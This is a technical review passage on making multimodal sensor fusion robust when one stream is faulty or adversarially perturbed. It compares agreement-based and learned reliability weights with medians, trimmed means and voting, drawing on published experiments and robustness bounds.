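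$$A_{mn} = \exp\left[-\frac{(\mu_m - \mu_n)^2}{2(\tilde u_m + \tilde u_n)}\right],$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Compatibility falls most when two confident experts disagree.

The experts then go through two rounds of what Hou and colleagues call negotiation. In each round, an expert's probability moves towards a weighted average of the others. Reliable and compatible experts pull harder, and unreliable ones move further. The final weight of each expert is proportional to

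$$c_m\left[\beta + (1-\beta)s_m\right],$$

where $s_m$ is its average compatibility with the others. With $\beta = 0.4$, an expert that nobody supports still keeps 40% of the weight its reliability would earn. Hou and colleagues included this term so that a reliable expert would not lose its influence merely for disagreeing with the majority.

The same term protects a stream under attack. If every expert in the worked example has a past accuracy of 0.7 and a usual uncertainty of 0.16, the compatibility of streams 1 and 3 is still 0.75, although their predictions contradict each other. Streams 1 and 3 tie for the highest reliability, so neither prediction changes. Stream 2 is less certain, and negotiation pulls its prediction from 0.80 down to 0.75. The dissenting stream ends up with a weight of 0.37, more than stream 2's 0.26, and the output is 0.57. With these settings, CONFER treats a confidently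 wrong expert as reliable, so it does no better than confidence weighting.

On ordinary data the negotiation seems to help. In the quarter of MAHNOB-HCI samples with the most conflict, it corrected 21.9% of the wrong predictions about whether an emotion was pleasant and changed only 0.37% of predictions from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points there, compared with 1.0 point in the quarter with the least conflict. Across the whole dataset, CONFER reached 85.4% accuracy on people absent from training, and the best alternative reached 77.8%. On AMIGOS, a similar dataset, its lead over simple late fusion was only 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 12 points from person to person.

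Hou and colleagues tested robustness by flipping 30% of the training labels. CONFER's accuracy was then 72.3%, compared with 65.0% for a plain fusion model with the same encoders. The paper includes no tests with corrupted inputs, so the results don't show what happens when one stream is noisy, missing or under attack.

### Disagreement as one input to a learned weight

Instead of fixing in advance how much disagreement should cost a stream, a designer can let training decide. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Multimodal Consensus for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, do this for film clips with text, sound and video. Each stream's model predicts a sentiment score $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ that expresses its uncertainty. A small network then computes a reliability $r_i$ from the stream's embedding, its prediction, its variance and its mean distance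 from the other predictions, which is the $d_i$ of the plain rule. The output is

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i (r_i/\sigma_i^2)\,\mu_i}{\sum_i r_i/\sigma_i^2}.$$

During training, the reliability network learns to give high values to whichever stream came closest to the right answer. It can therefore learn to sometimes favor a stream that disagrees with the others, which the plain rule cannot do.

The gains were largest where the streams disagreed. In the quarter of CMU-MOSI clips with the most disagreement, accuracy at telling positive from negative was 92.4% with these weights and 80.1% with a plain average of the same three predictions. On all clips, the figures were 86.6% and 78.1%. That comparison favours the learned weights, though, because the three models had trained together with them. A version trained with plain averaging from the start reached 82.6% on all clips, which cuts the advantage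 from 8.5 points to 4.

It is also doubtful how much of this comes from comparing streams. When Zhong and colleagues removed the distance $d_i$ from the network's inputs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points on CMU-MOSI and 4.2 on CH-SIMS, a set of Chinese film clips, but by less than half a point on two larger datasets. They used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be chance. On CMU-MOSI, the reliability, the inverse variance and the combined weight each identified the most accurate stream in 69.53% of clips. The figures would be identical if all three always ranked the same stream highest, presumably the text. The reliability of the text was almost unrelated to the size of its error, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

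The corruption tests used eight corruptions, which removed streams, deleted words, added random noise or reversed the sign of features. Averaged over the four datasets, the learned weights gave a smaller error than plain averaging in every case and better accuracy in all but one. When text was missing, accuracy was lower than with plain averaging, which a fixed preference for text would explain. An attack on the text would exploit the same weakness. An attacker could also try to lower the variance, since the attacked stream's own model computes it and a low value increases that stream's weight.

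### Influence mistaken for credibility

Another approach asks how much the answer would change without a given stream. Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, fuse the streams' predictions with a probabilistic circuit. This is a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution, and it can compute exactly what the prediction would be if one input were absent. The credibility of stream $i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the full prediction and the prediction without that stream:

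$$C_i = D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x, z)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x_{-i}, z)\big).$$

A neural network computes $z$, a summary of the situation, from all the embeddings and uses it to set the circuit's weights for each example. An older, static version has no $z$ and uses the same weights for every example.

The formula measures a stream's influence on the answer, which is almost the reverse of its agreement with the other streams. Removing a stream that confirms what the others already establish barely changes the answer, so that stream scores near zero, while a stream that overturns the answer scores high. The score is a sensible measure of credibility only if the circuit has already learned to keep bad streams from influencing the answer.

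To test this, Tenali and colleagues created conflicts between pictures of handwritten digits and recordings of spoken digits. They replaced the picture in some examples of 1, 5 and 8, and the recording in some examples of 0, 6 and 7, with one from a different digit. The replacement rate in training was 70%. The table gives accuracy when all parts are trained jointly and the fusion averages the two predictions, weighted by their credibility.

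| Share of the chosen digits' test examples with a replaced stream | Static credibility | Context-specific credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.74% | 98.64% |
| 50% | 84.35% | 97.91% |
| 100% | 70.09% | 97.42% |

The static version often treated the picture as false when the recording was the false one. Its final score was about 70%, the same as a model would get by always relying on the recording, since the recordings are false for three digits out of ten. Because its weights were fixed, it could not switch to relying on the picture when the recording was false.

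The context-specific version did far better, but the corruption followed a pattern it could learn. If the recording says "five", a contradictory picture is probably the false one, because the team replaced pictures of fives and never recordings of them. The conflict may even reveal the answer. When the circuit produced the prediction directly, accuracy on the digits rose from 99.24% without conflict to 99.61% with full conflict. In a similar test on indoor scenes with colour and depth images, one version improved from 55.86% to 64.22% as conflict increased. Tenali and colleagues suggest that the added noise acts as a regulariser, but they varied it only at test time. A simpler explanation is that a mismatch shows that the scene belongs to one of the six corrupted categories.

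Real attackers don't limit themselves to a fixed set of answers for each stream. Tenali and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions are synthetic and tied to the categories, and that the context-specific version needs every stream to be present. Swapping inputs produces clean data that disagrees, which the tests of the odd-one-out network lacked, but nobody has yet tried their system on conflicts that aren't tied to the categories.

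### A reference point outside the two sensors

*Cocoon* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a fusion method for camera and LiDAR, deals with the tie between two streams by comparing both with the training data. It starts from a detector that examines several hundred candidate objects in a scene. For each candidate, a small network maps the camera and LiDAR features into a common space, which contains one learned centre for each class of object, such as cars or pedestrians. Training places each centre at the point with the least total distance to the features of its class from both sensors (their geometric median).

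A sensor's score for a candidate is the distance from its features to the nearest centre. The method then finds the share of scores from a separate set of ordinary scenes that are at least as large. The higher the share, the more typical the features. If the share is 0.6 for the camera and 0.2 for the LiDAR, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A further factor gives more weight to the sensor whose nearest centre changes less from one layer of the detector to the next.

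Cho and colleagues tested Cocoon with rain, darkness, random image noise, a total camera blackout, thinned LiDAR data and badly aligned sensors. It helped most clearly in the blackout, where mean average precision was 45.1 with equal weights and 51.3 with a faster variant of Cocoon that computes scores in only half the layers. On clean data, the full method gained only 0.6 points. In a test of only 120 samples with a different detector, the gain under a blackout was 0.1 points. The full method increased the first detector's processing time from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds per scene, and the faster variant increased it to 1.3.

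A black image produces features unlike anything in the training data, so a typicality score should catch it. But a targeted attack could move a pedestrian's camera features close to the centre for traffic cones. Those features would look typical, so Cocoon would give the camera more weight. No published test shows how easily PGD could do this.

MoME, the detector with three decoders, sends each candidate object to only one of them. Its router uses a small window of camera and LiDAR features around the candidate to choose the camera, LiDAR or joint decoder. With two streams, the camera and LiDAR decoders correspond to the leave-one-out experts of the odd-one-out design. The training is similar too, since the router learns from labels. However, Park and colleagues trained it only on data with one sensor missing entirely or both present.

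| Condition | Joint decoder | LiDAR decoder | Camera decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| All cameras off | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LiDAR off | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| LiDAR sees only 120° | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the camera images | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The router generalized well to a LiDAR with a narrow view. Its precision was 50.6, compared with 43.9 for CMT, an earlier detector that also trained with missing sensors. When all LiDAR data was missing, the router's precision was 42.5 and CMT's was 38.3. The routing added only 4 milliseconds to CMT's 270. But when mud covered parts of the images, the router still sent most candidates to the joint decoder. Its precision was then 65.6, compared with 65.0 for CMT and 67.2 for another detector without routing.

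An image with a small adversarial perturbation looks much more like a clean image than like a missing one. MoME's router is trained with labels that select the joint decoder whenever both sensors are on, so under attack it would probably still use that decoder, which reads the attacked stream. Training the router on PGD examples might change this, but Park and colleagues did not try it.

### When a learned weight rises with the damage

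Any learned weight raises the same question of whether it falls when its stream gets worse in a way that training never covered. Information-gated fusion, which also learns a weight for each stream, was trained on the same kinds of damage it was later tested on. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, October 2026) measured the weights directly under unfamiliar corruption. It combined chest X-rays, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and laboratory tests to recognise an enlarged heart.

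Each stream's encoder outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and a small additional network turns these into a reliability $r_m$ between 0 and 1. The stream contributes to the fused estimate in proportion to $r_m/\sigma_m^2$, its effective precision. Palo and colleagues added the reliability because a corrupted stream can produce a wrong estimate with a low variance. But their network computes $r_m$ from the stream's own output, without comparing that output with the other streams.

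The team damaged one stream at a time by adding noise to the ECG, blurring and adding noise to the X-ray, or replacing laboratory values with random numbers.

| Quantity | Clean | Mild damage | Moderate damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of laboratory tests | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Reliability of X-ray | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Reliability of ECG | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
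| Effective precision of ECG | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.230 |

The laboratory weight changed as intended. The ECG weight fell at first, but under severe noise it rose above its noise-free value and the ECG's effective precision nearly doubled, while the model's score fell from 0.758 to 0.745. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 means guessing. These weights come from one trained model, so the weighting might fail on a different stream in another training run.

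Even the success with laboratory tests is weaker than it looks. Replacing all the laboratory values with random numbers raised the score to 0.769, and leaving the tests out raised it to 0.766. The model apparently did better without this stream, so discounting it did no harm. On a second task, predicting deaths within 48 hours from four streams, the reliabilities hardly changed when the data were severely damaged, and two of them rose slightly along with the variance. A competing model without these weights scored slightly higher on damaged data, at 0.859 against 0.856.

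Palo and colleagues prove that a stream's influence on the fused mean disappears as its reliability approaches zero. The proof varies the stream's mean while holding its reliability and variance fixed, but an attack changes all three at once because they come from the same input. If random noise can double a stream's effective precision, an attacker who follows the gradient presumably can too. The plain agreement rule is safer here because every distance it uses depends partly on a stream the attacker does not control.

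### Streams that disagree without an attack

When a sarcastic speaker says something kind in a sour voice, the words disagree with the voice and the face, even though none of the three is faulty. Annotators of CH-SIMS rated the words, voice and face of each clip separately, as well as the whole clip, so we can estimate how common such disagreement is. The results of Zhong and colleagues imply that in about half of the test clips, at least one of these ratings differed from the others on whether the clip was positive, negative or neutral. Their system correctly judged whether a clip was positive for 92.5% of the clips with consistent ratings and 78.4% of the rest.

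In one clip, annotators rated the words 1.0, the voice 0.2 and the face −1.0, on a scale from −1 to 1. They rated the whole clip −0.6, so the face conveyed the clip's meaning. Applying the agreement rule to these ratings, with distances as a share of the scale and $\tau = 0.1$, gives the face a weight of 0.04 and the voice 0.84. The weighted result is 0.24, which is mildly positive. The plain average, 0.07, is also wrong but closer. The rule failed because it treated a difference in content as a fault, although no one had attacked the clip and each rating was correct for its stream.

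Sensors that measure the same scene have this problem as well. Cocoon gives the example of a pedestrian standing next to a traffic cone and a construction vehicle. The camera features stayed close to the centre for pedestrians in all six layers of the detector. The LiDAR features were much further from any centre in some layers, and in two of the six the nearest centre belonged to another class. The camera should get more weight in this case, but the LiDAR should get more if mud covers that part of the image. A third sensor would not necessarily help, because a radar might confuse the same objects as the LiDAR, and the agreement rule would then discount the camera.

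How much this reduces accuracy depends on how often a stream is right when it disagrees with all the others. Suppose a single stream correctly contradicts the others in 50 clips out of 1,000, and an attacker has perturbed one stream in 1 clip out of 1,000. A rule that always overrides the disagreeing stream gets 50 clips wrong to get one right. It may still be worth using if ordinary faults, such as noise or a loose cable, cause many more incorrect disagreements. An attacker who knows the rule can also choose clips in which the clean streams already disagree, as in the example where the output fell to 0.38.

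Raising $\tau$, or adding a term like CONFER's $\beta$, protects a stream that correctly disagrees with the others, but it protects an attacked stream equally. Agreement alone can't separate the two cases, since in both a confident stream contradicts the rest. Separating them requires additional evidence, and the ECG weights show how such evidence can fail.

A system can also report the disagreement instead of resolving it. Hou and colleagues sort samples into three groups by how much conflict remains after negotiation and how uncertain the experts are. On MAHNOB-HCI, predictions about pleasantness were wrong in 4.1% of the samples with consensus, 16.1% of those with lasting dissent and 20.0% of those with high uncertainty. For samples in the last two groups, a car could slow down and a medical system could pass the case to a doctor. An attacker could force many such interruptions by perturbing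 one stream, but an interruption is usually less dangerous than a confident wrong answer.

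## Median, trimmed mean and voting

An attacker can try to manipulate the measured distances that an agreement weight depends on, and the trained network that its learned versions also use. The median, the trimmed mean and the majority vote are simpler. They work best with many similar inputs, but a multimodal network usually has two or three dissimilar ones. Most of the relevant experiments are therefore only analogous to multimodal fusion. Their inputs come from machines that train a model together, panels of language models or cars that share sensor data.

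### The rules and their breakdown points

Each rule takes $k$ vectors $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ of equal length and returns one vector. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate separately. The trimmed mean sorts the values in each coordinate, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the other $k - 2f$. The geometric median treats each vector as a point and returns the point with the least total distance to all of them:

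$$\arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \|y - z_i\|.$$

The medoid minimises the same sum but chooses only among the inputs, so its output is always one of the $z_i$.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Bad inputs that break it when $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/k$ | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping $f$ from each end | $(f+1)/k$ | 2 (with $f = 1$) |
| Coordinate-wise median, geometric median, medoid | $\lfloor (k+1)/2 \rfloor / k$ | 2 |

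None of these rules helps with two streams. The median of two numbers is by convention their mean, and trimming one value from each end leaves nothing to average. Every point on the line segment between the two embeddings has the same total distance to them, so the geometric median is not unique and the medoid is a tie. With three or four streams, trimming one value from each end leaves only the middle one or two, so the trimmed mean equals the coordinate-wise median. The two can differ only with five or more streams.

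Voting combines the streams' predictions. In a hard vote, each stream names one class, and the class with the most votes wins. A soft vote averages the probabilities that the streams give to each class. Neither result can move arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is of little use here, and robustness depends instead on the winner's lead. An attacker who controls $f$ votes can move each one from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by $2f$, so the winner is safe only if it leads by more than $2f$. With three streams and an attacker who may choose any one of them, only a unanimous vote is safe.

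### The agreement rule is a soft medoid

The medoid makes an abrupt choice, which is awkward to train through. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replaced it with a weighted average that they call the Soft Medoid. Its weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|z_i - z_j\|\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|z_q - z_j\|\right)}.$$

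Apart from the measure of distance, this is the plain agreement rule with $T = (k-1)\tau$, and it becomes the medoid as the temperature $T$ approaches zero.

Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid has the same breakdown point as the medoid at every finite temperature. If a minority of inputs moves a distance $p$ from the rest, their weight falls exponentially with $p$. This outweighs the increase in distance, so their effect on the average approaches zero as $p$ grows. The agreement rule therefore has the same guarantee when it compares embeddings by ordinary distance.

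The guarantee covers extreme inputs, but moderate ones again do more harm. Suppose two clean streams have identical embeddings and the attacked one is a distance $p$ away. The median stays at the clean embedding, while the Soft Medoid moves away from it by $p/(2e^{p/T} + 1)$. This shift is largest, at about $0.16\,T$, when $p \approx 1.16\,T$.

Geisler and colleagues used the rule in graph neural networks, which update each node of a graph by averaging the embeddings of its neighbours. Each false link that an attacker adds brings an extra embedding into the average. The Soft Medoid increased robustness to such changes by a factor of 3 on the Cora ML dataset and 5.5 on Citeseer, and by a factor of 8 for nodes with few links. These results are only an analogy for sensor fusion, because a node can have dozens of neighbours and the same weights encode all of them. The team also tried a differentiable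 coordinate-wise median but found it too slow to repeat at every node. Its slowness would matter less in a network that fuses three embeddings once.

### Embeddings need a common space

A median compares the first coordinate of one embedding with the first coordinate of another, which is meaningful only if both coordinates represent the same thing. Training encoders separately doesn't ensure this. Suppose three encoders each have one coordinate for "car" and one for "person", but the third encoder has them in the opposite order. When all three detect a car, they output (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The median is (1, 0), which discards the third encoder's output even though that encoder is right. Concatenation doesn't have this problem, because the later layers learn what each coordinate means for each encoder.

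A designer can add a small network after each encoder and train these networks to map the same scene to nearly the same vector, much as Cocoon does for camera and LiDAR features. The rule can instead combine predictions, whose coordinates already stand for the same classes in every stream. Both options discard information, and the odd-one-out network did worse when it compared predictions.

Even in a common space, the median removes information that only one stream carries. If the camera records that a traffic light is red, and the radar and LiDAR have zero in that coordinate, the median is zero even if nobody has attacked the camera. The same happens with one-hot votes, which have a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. If three streams vote for different classes, their votes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has one 1 and two 0s, so the median is (0, 0, 0), which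 favours no class. The mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which also favours no class but is still a valid set of probabilities. If two streams agree, the median is their vote, so the coordinate-wise median of three one-hot votes is a strict majority vote.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, studied the same weakness in distributed training, where a server combines gradients from many machines. They call such rules "middle-seekers". If an odd number of machines each send +1 or −1 at random, the true average is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, even with a very large number of honest machines. In a more realistic test, half of the images of handwritten digits belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. Models trained with the middle-seeking rules learned only the two most common of the ten classes, even with no attacker present.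 The same weakness applies to fusion, because a rule that discards whatever is far from the middle also discards rare, correct information.

### How far one stream can still move the result

The breakdown point says whether an attacker can move the output without limit. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measured how far the output can move short of that. Let $C$ be the set of $k - f$ clean inputs and $\bar z_C$ their average. A rule $A$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any inputs and any such set,

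$$\|A(z_1, \ldots, z_k) - \bar z_C\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \|z_i - \bar z_C\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the clean inputs. If the clean inputs agree exactly, the variance is zero and the attacker can't change the output. The more they differ, the more the attacker can change it.

For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues proved the bound with

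$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{k - 2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{k - 2f}\right).$$

They also proved that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(k - 2f)$.

| Streams, one of them bad | $\kappa$ proved for the trimmed mean | $\kappa$ proved for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians | Lowest $\kappa$ possible for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 7.11 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1.44 | 5.76 | 0.20 |

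The proof of the last column is easy to follow for three inputs, say 0, 0 and 1. If the 1 is bad, the clean inputs agree perfectly, so the rule has to output 0. If instead one of the zeros is bad, the clean inputs are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The output of 0 then has a squared error of 0.25, so $\kappa$ is at least 1. With only three inputs, not knowing which stream is bad can therefore cause a large error.

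For three streams, the bounds of 12 and 16 are much too loose. The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median are the same rule in this case, and its exact value is 1. In any coordinate, the median of two clean values and one attacked value lies between the clean ones, so its distance from their midpoint is at most half the gap between them. The square of half the gap is the variance of the clean values, so the squared distance is at most that variance. No rule can do better than the median of three by this measure.

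The attacker still has a lot of freedom. The two clean embeddings are opposite corners of a box, and if the attacker places the third embedding anywhere inside it, the coordinate-wise median is that third embedding, unchanged. A well-trained common space could make the box small on KITTI, where three streams describe the same objects. The box would probably be large on EPIC-Kitchens, where motion and sound often have little in common.

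Experiments on distributed training show how much differences among honest inputs matter. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 17 machines, 4 of them malicious, and gave each machine a very different mix of digits. Without malicious machines, accuracy was 98%. Under the most damaging of five attacks, it fell to 19% with the coordinate-wise median, 27% with the trimmed mean and 58% with the geometric median. Replacing each input with the average of its $k - f$ nearest inputs, itself included, before applying the rule raised these accuracies to 75%, 79% and 75%.

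The remedy needs many inputs. With three streams, it averages each embedding with its nearest neighbour, which may be the attacked one, so it can spread the attack to the clean streams. Allouah and colleagues prove a bound of $8f(\kappa + 1)/(k - f)$ for it. For three inputs the bound is at least 4, which is worse than the bound for the median alone.

### Combinations that look normal one coordinate at a time

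A coordinate-wise rule can output a combination that no clean stream supports. Suppose the clean embeddings are (0, 0) and (4, 4), with midpoint (2, 2), and compare a moderate and an extreme attack in the same direction.

| Attacked embedding | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (1.3, 2.7) | (0, 4) | (0.8, 3.2) |
| (−100, 104) | (−32, 36) | (0, 4) | (0.8, 3.2) |

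Both medians limit the effect of the extreme attack, but the mean does not. Under the moderate attack, however, the mean stays closest to the midpoint, and the coordinate-wise median returns the attacker's vector, which matches a clean stream in each coordinate but neither stream as a whole. The geometric median does better than the coordinate-wise median because it uses distances between whole vectors. Its output always lies where the lines to the two clean embeddings meet at an angle of 120° or more, so if those embeddings are a distance $L$ apart, the output is at most $0.29L$ from the line between them, compared with $0.5L$ for the coordinate-wise median.

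Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, tested the geometric median on panels of three language models that grade answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. It replaced the usual average of the models' scores. They swapped a random share of the models' score sets for false ones. In one condition, each false score was either the lowest or the highest possible, chosen independently for each quality, so that single scores looked plausible but the combination did not.

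On the HelpSteer 2 dataset, with 30% false score sets of this kind, a small panel had a typical error of 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median in this condition and about equally well in the others. When Acharya and colleagues instead inserted extremely large false scores at a rate of 40%, the error reached about 4,951 with the mean and 9.2 with the geometric median. The scores run from 0 to 4, so both estimates are useless. At that rate, two or more of the three models give false scores in about 35% of cases, and a false majority is beyond the geometric median's breakdown point.

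The geometric median was nearly as accurate as the mean on clean data, with an error at most 6.4% higher. When the team added unbiased noise instead of false scores, the mean did slightly better, as expected from theory. The experiment is only an analogy for multimodal fusion, because all the models read the same text and use the same scale, so their scores share a space from the start. The false scores also came from fixed procedures, whereas a PGD attacker would search for the worst point that gets past the rule.

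### Hard votes and averaged scores

When a network averages logits, the raw scores before they become probabilities, one stream can outweigh all the others if its scores are extreme enough. In a hard vote, an attacker who manipulates one stream gains only one vote, whether that stream favours the wrong answer by 4 points or by 400. However, changing that vote takes less manipulation than overturning the average, because the stream only has to score a wrong answer above the right one.

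Averaging probabilities instead of logits, called a soft vote, also limits each stream's influence, since no probability exceeds 1. With two classes and three streams, suppose an attacker reduces one stream's probability for the right answer to zero. The soft vote is still correct only if the two clean streams' probabilities for that answer add up to more than 1.5. A hard vote only needs each of them to be above 0.5, which is easier. With any number of classes, if the attacker can make one stream output any probabilities, a hard vote of three streams withstands every attack that a soft vote withstands. This is because if a clean stream prefers a wrong class, the attacker can defeat the soft vote by putting all of the attacked stream's probability on that class, and the other clean stream can't make up the difference.

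A hard vote needs streams that are accurate on their own. Yang and colleagues trained models on single streams and on pairs. On EPIC-Kitchens, the video frames alone gave the right action in 18.7% of clips, motion alone in 19.0% and sound alone in 12.1%. If an attacker makes the frames vote for a wrong action, a strict majority for the right one requires both motion and sound to be right, which can happen in at most 12.1% of clips. A model trained on motion and sound together was right in 21.9%.

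On CMU-MOSI, reviews were correctly classified as positive or negative 69.1% of the time from video, 59.3% from sound and 75.2% from text. The same reasoning gives an upper limit for every attack on the two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and attacked stream | Most a majority vote could score | Odd-one-out network | Model trained on the other two streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, video frames | 12.1% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
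| EPIC, motion | 12.1% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| EPIC, sound | 18.7% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| MOSI, sound | 69.1% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| MOSI, video | 59.3% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| MOSI, text | 59.3% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

In all six cases, the odd-one-out network scored higher than a majority vote of these single-stream models could. The ceilings on the vote's accuracy assume that the attacked stream always votes for a wrong answer. This is nearly true of PGD on EPIC-Kitchens, but replacing one word per sentence may often fail on MOSI, so a vote could do somewhat better there. But a vote would reach its ceiling only if the stronger of the two clean streams were right every time the weaker one was. If their successes were independent, a majority would be right in only 2.3% of EPIC-Kitchens clips when the video frames are attacked.

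If an attacker can choose a different stream for each clip, all three streams must be right before the attack, which lowers the ceiling on EPIC-Kitchens to 12.1%. A tie-breaking rule, such as following the motion stream when all three disagree, would help against a careless attacker, but a better-informed one would make the attacked stream agree with whichever clean stream is wrong.

A vote does poorly on this benchmark because it counts only first choices. The right action ranked first in 19.0% of clips for motion and 12.1% for sound, but it was in the top five in 48.4% and 35.9%. A trained fusion model can combine two partial indications into a correct answer. KITTI would suit voting much better. For cars at medium difficulty, the camera alone reached a precision of 92.9, the LiDAR depth map 87.0 and the stereo depth map 88.3, compared with 93.5 for all three together. A program would first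 have to match the boxes that the three detectors drew for the same car. It could then keep the boxes that at least two detectors support and take the median position of each edge.

### More streams from the same source

All these bounds improve as $k$ grows, so a designer might try to create extra streams, most simply by treating each frame of a video as one. In the UCF101 test described earlier, attacking one frame did less damage as Yang and colleagues averaged more frames.

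| Frames averaged | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one frame attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.4% | 46.9% | 25.5 points |
| 3 | 73.0% | 62.0% | 11.0 points |
| 4 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 7.3 points |
| 5 | 73.5% | 67.0% | 6.5 points |

Even a plain average of three frames kept most of its accuracy, unlike mean fusion of three modalities on EPIC-Kitchens. The choice of fusion rule may therefore matter less than how closely the clean inputs agree. Yang and colleagues do not report a median of the same frames, which would have tested this directly.

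Extra frames offer little protection against an attacker who controls the camera, because that attacker can alter all of them. The method in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (Yeo, Kar and colleagues, 2021) has the same weakness, because it derives all its cues from one photograph. These cues include the photograph's edges, a greyscale version and a blurred version. A separate network makes a prediction from each cue, such as the direction each visible surface faces, and the method averages the predictions with weights based on each network's estimated uncertainty. The cues fail in different ways under ordinary distortion. For example, changing the photograph's brightness affects the edges very little. The paper reports better robustness to adversarial perturbations too, but a perturbed photograph feeds every cue, so there is no guarantee that most cues are unaffected. The method uses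 no median or vote, and is included here only as an earlier way to get several predictions from one sensor.

Honest errors can coincide as well. Acharya and colleagues found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of different language models. If the errors of $N$ models have correlation $\gamma$, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging $N/(1 + (N-1)\gamma)$ independent models. With a correlation of 0.49, three models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models never raises this number above about 2. In fusion, a third stream computed from the same camera as the first adds a vote but often repeats the first stream's mistake.

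### Training an aggregator around a trimmed mean

Keeping the output close to the clean average does not guarantee the right answer. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, give the example of an average prediction of $(0.5,\ 0.5 - \varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$ for three classes. The vector $(0.5 - \varepsilon,\ 0.5,\ \varepsilon)$ is as close to it as anyone likes if $\varepsilon$ is small, yet it favours a different class. The lead of the top class therefore matters too. They prove that the trimmed mean gives the same answer as the clean average whenever that lead is at least

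$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa k}{k - f}} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{k - f}}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clean predictions for the class on which they differ most.

For three streams with one bad, the general formula for $\kappa$ makes the required lead $9.9\sigma$. If there are two possible answers and three clean streams give the right one probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average lead is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.08. The required lead is then about 0.81, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the right answer. With the exact value $\kappa = 1$, the required lead drops to $3.9\sigma$, or about 0.32, and the theorem does guarantee it. The guarantee also follows without the theorem, because the median stays at least 0.7 however one of these predictions changes.

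Dhasade and colleagues studied a server that sends one input to many separately trained models and combines their predictions, some of which an attacker has replaced. They compared the fixed rules with a trained aggregator, which passes each prediction through the same small network, combines the outputs and passes the result through a second network. The aggregator combines the outputs with an average during training and a trimmed mean in use. Its training includes attacks on random selections of models. The table gives accuracy under the worst of six attacks, with 4 of 17 models corrupted. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and AG-News contains news articles to sort by topic.

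| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.6% | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| Geometric median | 25.4% | 39.0% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| Trained aggregator with trimmed mean | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |

The fixed robust rules were hardly better than the mean, and sometimes worse. One reason is that probabilities are bounded, so there were no extreme inputs to distort the mean. Another is that the models had learned from different mixes of classes, so even uncorrupted models often disagreed. On CIFAR-100, with more uneven mixes and 3 of 10 models corrupted (close to one stream in three), the coordinate-wise median scored 16.5%, the mean 19.7%, the trimmed mean 24.0% and the trained aggregator 33.2%.

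A separate comparison, over five attacks, measured how much the trimmed mean and adversarial training each contributed to the trained aggregator. On CIFAR-100, the aggregator scored 47.4% with neither, 67.0% with the trimmed mean alone, 65.1% with adversarial training alone and 68.0% with both. On the other two datasets, the trimmed mean alone added 1 point or less, so the benefit of using a robust rule inside a trained network can depend heavily on the task.

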